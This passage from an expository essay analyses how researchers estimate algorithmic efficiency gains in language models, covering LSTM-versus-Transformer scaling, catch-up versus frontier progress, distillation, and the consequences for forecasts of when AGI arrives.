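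Models of different sizes from the same year help to separate the two effects, and the collection includes some, with training compute that spans eight orders of magnitude. But this comparison also assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, part of the gain from methods looks like a gain from compute, and the true rate of progress is faster than the estimate. The true rate is slower if laboratories with little compute make up for it with better methods.

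In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepted that progress might be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, the training compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, which would be slower than anything Cotra assumed.

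The 22,000-fold gain is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues reported that no pair of models in their data differed by anything close to that much. This is unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 trained a recurrent network with the enormous amount of compute the comparison needs. They added that their result gave no good reason to think modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Cotra's lowest anchor, 10^28 FLOP, is a million times the top of that range. Applying the rate to AGI assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which had already proved false for the chess engines.

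*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example of how gains that grow with scale would distort the measurement. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times as much compute at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, and nobody improves anything in between. As models grow, the fitted formula would still show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 1.4 times a year. The essay concludes that the eight-month figure is mostly a product of the method. Ho and colleagues had tried variants with changing exponents, which could have picked up such an effect, and found little sign of it. But most of their models lay in a range of compute where even two well-known scaling laws with very different exponents are hard to tell apart. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later suggested that the effect is large.

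### What a text-prediction score leaves out

Perplexity is useful because researchers reported it throughout the period, but it can change for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that one year of better methods lowers it by about 10%. They also cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without enlarging the dataset, lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop equals nearly four years of progress at the average rate, and some of it came from training on text similar to the test. The team expected the problem to affect only a few models, including GPT-2, from before developers routinely trained on Wikipedia.

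The formula cannot separate gains from better algorithms and gains from better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the measured gains, and Ho now agrees that it plays a large part. The cause matters when a forecaster applies the rate to AGI, because a dataset chosen to suit one task may save little compute on another. It may matter less to a forecaster who only wants to know how much compute a fixed result will take.

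A model can also become more useful without predicting text any better. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They left out everything developers do afterwards, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and getting the model to reason step by step. This omission was moderate in 2023 but has become serious since developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason. The measured rate therefore underestimates overall progress.

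Later studies, such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), have therefore replaced perplexity with benchmark scores. Some find much faster rates, up to 60 times a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In 2026, Ho's best guess for all stages of training combined was about 10 times a year, which halves the compute needed every three and a half months. He gave an 80% range of 2 to 50 times and said his estimates might change from day to day.

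## From 2025: Efficiency gains that depend on scale

A yearly rate of progress, whether threefold or tenfold, does not identify the innovations behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used experiments to try to trace the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues to individual innovations. The team included Neil Thompson, whose studies Shulman had cited in 2021.

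### Removing one improvement at a time

The team ran ablations on a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Component | Improvement tested | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals from growing or fading | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
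| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Position encoding, which marks word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, a step inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Schedule for the size of training steps | Best of three common schedules | Under 1.05 times |

These gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, the resulting "Retro Transformer" needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. A network from before the Transformer needed 7.9 times as much, although multiplying the gains predicted 21.7. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains that papers report for single changes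 will therefore overestimate progress.

Some innovations are hard to test at this size, so the team took figures from other papers. They allowed a factor of two for mixture-of-experts, three for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these uncertain factors included, the total gain was only 76-fold, about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain they wanted to explain.

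### LSTMs and Transformers at growing scale

The team then varied the amount of compute. They trained the modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate for each design and fitted a curve to the best loss it reached with training compute C:

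L = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, which they set at 1.9 for all three.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponent α determines how much a design gains from extra compute. Ten times the compute removes 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss (the part above 1.9) and 19% of the Retro Transformer's. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later refinements hardly changed it. The choice of optimizer also had little effect on it.

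The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew quickly even at small scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated only a sevenfold gain from the Transformer, though they warned that this estimate would be too low if the new design also made extra compute more useful.

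Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023:

| Innovation | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

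The gain in the second row also depends on scale. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters, and in 2022 the Chinchilla team found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. By the MIT team's formula, switching to the 2022 rule barely reduces the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP but reduces it by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. This estimate assumes that developers followed the 2020 recommendation until the 2022 finding appeared, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

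The reconstructed total is within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000, but this comparison understates the gap because the two figures cover different lengths of time. Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold gain took nine years. If the compute required halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, nearly 30 times the reconstructed total.

The total is also unstable. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. In the current version, changing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by up to a quarter in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, with the fitted loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Anson Ho, replying for Epoch AI, accepted that much of the measured progress probably depends on scale, but criticized the team for extrapolating "heroically" across five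 orders of magnitude. The LSTMs he looked at used less than 10^17 FLOP.

Better tuning might also help the LSTM. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. Few people have put comparable effort into tuning large LSTMs. The conclusion that two innovations account for most of the reconstructed gain is more robust than the estimate of the total, because it held under every change the team made to the exponents.

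### Why no single multiplier describes the gain

Suppose an old method follows L = E + A1 · C^(−a) and a new one follows L = E + A2 · C^(−b). To match a new model trained with C operations, the old method needs C_old, where

A1 · C_old^(−a) = A2 · C^(−b)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the efficiency ratio:

C_old / C = (A1/A2)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the ratio is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the ratio grows with compute. For the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, b/a − 1 is about 0.328, and the formula becomes

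C_old / C ≈ 7.7 × 10^(−5) · C^0.328

A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP then performs about as well as an LSTM trained with about 6 times as much compute. At 10^21 FLOP, the ratio is about 600. Every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by almost ten, even if neither design improves.

If the two designs were two years apart, comparing them at the smaller scale would suggest that compute requirements halve every nine months, while comparing them at the larger scale would give a halving time of less than three months. Estimates from the chess engines differed in the same way when the target changed.

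### The GPT-2 backtest

Yudkowsky had argued that, if requirements halve every two to three years, a pre-Transformer network should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and probably processed about 100 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 10^21 FLOP. Based on the fitted curves, an LSTM would have needed about 600 times as much, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is six times Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, though the run would have been very slow because an LSTM has to process text in order.

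The uncertainty is large. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter, as the MIT team did, gives a range of about 120 to 4,000 times. GPT-2 also trained on its small dataset many times over, so it may have been less efficient than the fitted Transformer. If it wasted two thirds of its compute, the central estimate falls to about 140. Yudkowsky's test allowed any recurrent or convolutional network available in 2017, while the team tested a plain single-layer LSTM. The team also gave all its networks only 128 tokens at a time, compared with GPT-2's 1,024, which probably favoured the LSTM.

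Still, none of these corrections brings the multiple close to two. A shorter halving time doesn't save the halving rule either. A 600-fold gain in two years is a halving every 2.6 months, and at that rate the next two years should have brought another 600-fold gain, but the refinements the team tested after 2017 saved only a factor of 1.33. Progress in language-model design looks much more like Yudkowsky's bursts than a steady decline, and the size of the burst depends on the target.

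On the fitted curve, an LSTM keeps improving, only more slowly, so the result does not support the strongest version of his objection, in which the old method stops improving and no amount of compute is enough. It also does not settle what would have happened under Cotra's definition of technical difficulty, which gives a well-funded team several years to adapt the known methods. A team that started in 2017 with unlimited money might have switched to Transformers.

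A long-range forecast can also still work when progress comes in bursts, if it only needs the average rate. The reconstructed gain of 3,360 times over eleven years is equivalent to halving the compute needed every 11 months. But one design contributed most of that gain, so the average over the next thirty years depends heavily on how many similarly important designs researchers find.

### When one curve depends on the other

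The crossing formula adds the yearly doublings of available compute, 1/d, to the yearly halvings of required compute, 1/h, as though they were independent. Scale-dependent gains link them. Suppose a forecaster states the requirement in terms of an old method, and a newer method's advantage grows in proportion to C^s. Each doubling of available compute then closes the gap by 1 + s doublings:

t = log2(R0/A0) / ((1 + s)/d + 1/h0)

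Here h0 is the halving time that would remain if available compute stopped growing. For the LSTM and the Transformer, s is about a third.

This example again uses a gap of 10^10, with h0 at three years. While available compute doubles every two years, requirements also appear to halve every two years. One forecaster assumes that this halving will continue whatever happens to compute, and another uses the formula above.

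| Available compute | Years to the crossing, independent curves | Years to the crossing, linked curves |
|---|---|---|
| doubles every year | 22 | 20 |
| doubles every 2 years | 33 | 33 |
| doubles every 4 years | 44 | 50 |
| stops growing | 66 | 100 |

Data from a period of steady compute growth fit both forecasts equally well. The forecasts diverge when that growth changes pace, as it does in Cotra's projection once spending reaches its limit. In her model, compute requirements keep falling regardless of how fast compute grows.

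The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows about fourfold a year, its historical rate. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because it is always twice as efficient as they are. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer, so a forecaster who applies a rate measured against LSTMs to her figures counts part of the Transformer's advantage twice.

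The second comparison may be too pessimistic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis, cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts also gains more at larger scales. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at only 10^20, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that it grows with scale.

Forethought also uses an earlier version of the MIT results to calculate the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and the halving time about 13 months instead of 7. Most of that smaller gain still comes from the switch to Transformers.

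Compute can also affect what researchers discover. In an experiment with a small budget, a scale-dependent method may look no better than a carefully tuned old one. With enough compute it performs much better, and Forethought suggests that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. This fits Shulman's view that software progress follows hardware, and Xu's suggestion that new algorithms matter mainly because they extend the range over which compute is useful. If they are right, slower growth in compute delays new discoveries as well as the gains from existing ones.

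But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed methods that favour large runs because its runs were growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. If they succeeded, the bottom row of the table would be too pessimistic.

Cases like DeepSeek-V3 are hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its Chinese developer used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, while a comparable Llama model took about 31 million on faster chips. A chip shortage had apparently encouraged efficiency. But the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, so a team with a tiny budget could not have benefited from them as much.

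### Byrnes's account of progress since 2018

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers happened years ago, and forecasts made today need to account for what has improved since. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sorted the improvements into five groups. He had never trained a language model and asked readers for corrections.

| Group | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
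|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizers, mixture-of-experts | Probably under 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla |
| Longer texts | Ways to save memory when a model reads long documents | Very important, but he had no figure |
| Tuning to particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3 to 20 times for a given setup, with a ceiling |
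| Better data | Expert-written, filtered and AI-generated text | Large for benchmark scores, but he had no figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, images | Important, but not really a gain in efficiency |

Byrnes puts the first group at about 30% a year, or a halving every 2.6 years, which is close to the average rate Cotra assumed. If he is right, her rate was reasonable for refinements to the learning algorithm, and the faster measured rates come from the Transformer's growing advantage and from better data. Forecasters predicting when a capability will become affordable should still count the gains from better data, provided that developers can keep improving it.

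Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months. This is close to the eight-month rate, but it measures cost rather than the number of operations. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning to hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, which is a halving every 16 months.

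Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account was possible, and others that multiply to 600 would fit equally well. Nanochat is about as capable as GPT-2, so its price provides no evidence about gains that appear only in much larger models.

Several readers disagreed with him. One pointed out that the MIT team had tested only about six innovations, and listed 15 more from recent Chinese models, including a version of Muon, an optimizer that the reader thought was worth a factor of two by itself. The MIT team replied that the paper covered only the period up to 2023 and that they considered many of the later innovations important. Byrnes raised his estimate for the first group from 3–5 times to 10 times. The MIT results are therefore weak evidence about the 2026 frontier, even if they explain the earlier period correctly.

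The same reader thought Byrnes had allowed too much for hardware tuning. Large training runs have used between about 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, so this share has improved less than twofold. Byrnes agreed that engineers mostly work to keep it from falling as clusters grow. He suspects that this explains part of a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If a larger cluster cuts the share from 60% to 40% and engineers restore it, a company might record a 1.5-fold gain in methods. The company's compute figure already includes the extra chips, so a forecast that used both numbers would count the same gain twice.

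Another reader objected to the last group. A small model that has learned to reason can match a larger one that has not, so one can express that improvement as a saving in compute. Byrnes answered that he was trying to explain Epoch AI's estimate, which used text prediction. His reply defends his explanation of the eight-month figure, but the reader's point matters more for a forecast of AGI, which is about what models can do.

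One reader also doubted that scale-dependence could have misled Ho and colleagues, because their formula should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. This objection is fair in principle, but the effects of model size and date are hard to separate in their data.

### Progress at a fixed scale

The most direct way to check these estimates is to hold compute roughly constant and see how much methods improve. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, comes close to this. Contestants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with at most 124 million active parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The fastest run sets the record, and every record comes with its code and training log.

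By 2026 contestants had cut the compute by a factor of nearly 30. Almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and faster software contributed only about 10%. The starting point was a copy of a 2019 model, so the compute needed fell by an average factor of 1.6 a year over seven years, halving every 17 or 18 months. That is close to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for image classifiers and only slightly faster than Cotra's two years.

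The calculation counts from 2019, but contestants made the whole improvement in about two years, and counting only those years would give a halving every five months. Counting from 2019 makes more sense because many of the early records came from adding ideas that the field had already developed, but it assumes that the competition's gains reflect the field's progress since then. The innovations in the MIT reconstruction account for only a 2.85-fold gain at this scale between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies a nearly 7-fold gain over the same period. Either the reconstruction omits useful innovations or the contestants have found tricks that help only in the competition.

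The speedrun provides some evidence on whether its tricks depend on scale. Keller Jordan, who founded it, has said that some of the winning ideas probably won't work at larger scales. A second track, with a model of about 350 million parameters, shows similar or slightly smaller gains. This suggests that most refinements do not become more valuable with size, but both models are tiny by current standards, and a competition at a fixed size gives entrants no reason to look for methods that help only at larger sizes. The rules also fix the data, so the records don't measure progress from better data.

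Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the data as well. They combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained each combination with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

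Those two factors multiply to 44, but the joint estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. In the MIT ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The recipes alone improved 1.24 times a year, slightly below Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms. The joint rate is equivalent to a halving every 18 months, almost the same as in the speedrun. This agreement is partly a coincidence, since one figure includes better data and the other does not.

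Patel and Han doubt that their split between data and recipes holds for frontier models. Small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think the main benefit of better recipes was making huge training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP, where such problems rarely arise, would miss most of that benefit.

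Observations of frontier models have the opposite weakness, because they include the right scale but researchers cannot control what changes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared improvements in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. But if part of the benefit of better methods appears only as compute grows, a statistical comparison can easily attribute that part to compute. The paper also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Whitfill had objected to Ho and colleagues' formula because it ignores such differences.

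## From 2025: Matching an old capability and reaching a new one

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities that can differ widely. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Frontier progress is the compute that better methods save the leading developer, at its own scale, when it builds a model more capable than any before it.

Suppose the leader spends 10^26 FLOP on a model that scores 100 on some scale. A year later a rival reaches 100 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so catch-up progress was twentyfold. Meanwhile the leader spends another 10^26 FLOP and reaches 110. If its old methods would have needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach 110, frontier progress was fourfold. The twentyfold figure compares two actual training runs, but researchers have to estimate the fourfold figure from a scaling law because nobody trained the larger model with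 the old methods.

A forecast of the first AGI should use the frontier rate, because whoever builds it will have no earlier AGI to copy. If the gap is again 10^10 and available compute doubles every two years, compute will meet the requirement in 13 years at a frontier rate of fourfold a year, but in 7 years at a catch-up rate of twentyfold. Using the catch-up rate would therefore put the first AGI about six years too early. The catch-up rate is still useful for estimating how soon other developers could afford AGI after the first one is built. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this spread the access effect.

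### The sixty-times estimate

Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for MIRI, posted on the forum LessWrong, covers only catch-up progress. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. The models came out between March 2023 and September 2025.

For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, Scher picked the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their compute to estimate the yearly rate at which the required compute fell.

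| Score to match | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |

The median over all the scores is 16 times a year. The figure of 60 is a weighted average of the slopes, rounded up from 57, with weights that Scher chose by judgement. Much of it comes from the score of 45, where six models released within seven months produced the rate of 30,000. Without that score, the weighted average falls to about 25.

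The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a similar score and a much lower compute estimate. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. The lines for low scores have a related problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. The lines for 5 and 10 therefore start from a model far better than they require, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper.

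Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate. A model whose compute is underestimated is therefore likely to end up on the line. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200 times a year, until Scher found mistakes in the database entries for a few small models.

Scher preferred the Artificial Analysis index to Epoch AI's own index because it is a plain average of test scores, which is easier to interpret. But the Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to ten different tests, and several of them involve using software tools. Hardly anyone trained models to do that in 2023, so old models look worse on the index than they did on the tasks of their time. Some of the older scores are also estimates of unknown origin, although starting the analysis in July 2024 barely changes the result.

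Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, argued in the comments that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which had both apparently been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, test questions leak into training data, and newer models do more computation when they answer. All of these make newer models appear to need less training compute than equally useful older ones.

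Shah and Scher ended up fairly close. Shah agreed that a threefold gain per year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and Scher's overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both then forecast the least compute that would reach a score of 65 by September 2026, compared with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall, and Shah forecast 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold fall.

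### Estimating the gain at the frontier

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (Shah among them), comes closer to the rate that a forecast of AGI needs. The team first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, assuming that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could fit all these numbers together. They then related capability to training compute F:

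C = k · ln F + b

The term k measures how much a fixed training recipe gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Last year's methods would therefore need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to match this year's best model.

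This estimates the run that nobody carried out, and it depends heavily on k. The estimate is 4 times a year from the Llama 2 models alone and 20 times a year from the Llama 3.1 models. Across all three generations, the intervals run from no progress to 50 times a year. Scher criticised the team for basing its main result on only twelve models. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption that was badly wrong for LSTMs and Transformers.

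In an appendix, the team used the same data to measure catch-up progress directly, much as Scher did. The median was a factor of about 10 per year, with results from 2 to 400. This is higher than the frontier estimate, as expected if copying is easier than leading, but the ranges overlap too much to establish a difference. Frontier progress could even be faster in some periods, because when extra compute helps the leader very little, a modest improvement in methods is worth a large multiple of compute.

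The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. With training compute held fixed, better methods would have added about 0.3 a year, roughly half of the improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to a title listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. With k at 0.168, that difference of 0.56 is equivalent to at least a 28-fold increase in compute. OpenAI released the two models about six months apart. Much of the gain came from training GPT-5 to reason at length before answering, a change a developer can make only once. The gain is real frontier progress, but doubling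 the exponent to get a yearly rate would make little sense.

### Why the second model is cheaper

Distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on a large "teacher" model's outputs, is the clearest reason for catch-up progress to outpace progress toward new capabilities. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute. If training the teacher took 10^25 FLOP, training such a student would take 3 × 10^23, and a chart of the least compute used to reach each capability level would show a 33-fold gain. But the student could not exist without the teacher, and training both would take slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, before counting the computation that generated the training examples.

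The saving also varies with how broad the capability is. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examined small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by training on its outputs. Matching a given score took several times less pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. On GPQA, R1 scored 72%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Ho guesses that a broad set of abilities takes a few times less compute with distillation, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the original kept them all.

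Distillation probably doesn't explain most of the measured rate, though. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, and including them only lowers it from 6× to about 5× per year. But this check may miss some distilled models, because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Ho suspects that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model at its release, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, the published compute of some frontier models also omits the compute used to train their teacher models.

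A developer matching an existing capability also needs less compute for research. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, which the figure for the final training run excludes. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, its rivals learned that the approach worked, and several released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

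Better data can also make catching up appear to take little compute if developers pay experts to write examples of a benchmark's tasks. But the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data for their own best models, which they would be unlikely to do if that data only helped others catch up. Estimates of frontier progress should therefore include gains from better data, though benchmark scores may improve more than general ability.

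Most databases don't count the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards the successful attempts. A model with a small pretraining run and a large reinforcement-learning run will therefore look much more efficient than it is. Scher thought the uncounted share of compute was under 10% for nearly all the models in the analysis, with Grok 4 an exception, but it is likely to be larger for newer models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei described companies racing to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

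Text-prediction scores do not capture the gains from this stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the trend in the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models. According to a Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5.

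### What falling prices measure

Researchers can also study efficiency through prices, which have the advantage that companies publish them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest available prices for each model from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks).

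They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they repeated this with open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so no provider can charge much more than the cost of running them. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year.

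| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Open-weight models only | After removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | too few models | |

The remaining factor of about three is the researchers' estimate of algorithmic progress in running models. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The result also depends on selecting the best-value models. When they included all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score rose slightly after the hardware adjustment, and the AIME figure fell to 1.9. In the comments on an earlier draft, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a reader doubted that the lowest price equals the cost of running a model. The researchers agreed that many providers set prices for fast service,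 and hoped that picking the cheapest provider reduced the problem.

A factor of three a year is about the same rate as the eight-month halving time for text prediction, but it doesn't confirm that estimate, because the first measures the price of running a model and the second measures the compute needed to train one. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, while running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Suppose a developer halves N, triples D and gets the same score. Running the model then takes half as much compute per token, while training it takes 1.5 times as much. Developers who expect millions of users have good reason to make that trade, which lowers the price of the capability even though it increases the compute needed for training.

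Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation accounts for most of the fall in running costs. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, so a smaller model can reach the same score. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the top group of scores and 1.7 for the bottom group. This fits his explanation, although Gundlach and colleagues mention mixture-of-experts designs as another possible cause.

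### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models make it harder to state a requirement in training compute alone. A model that reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and picks the best, can solve problems it would fail if it had to answer at once. The requirement is then a function R(t, c), where c is the computation allowed for each task. Raising c lowers the training compute needed for a given score even if training methods have not improved.

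In Scher's own check of the sixty-times rate, a drop in training compute came with a similar rise in the cost of running the test. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, the same developer's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold reduction that closely matches the rate. But the newer model reasons before answering and produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the test cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, also an 11-fold difference.

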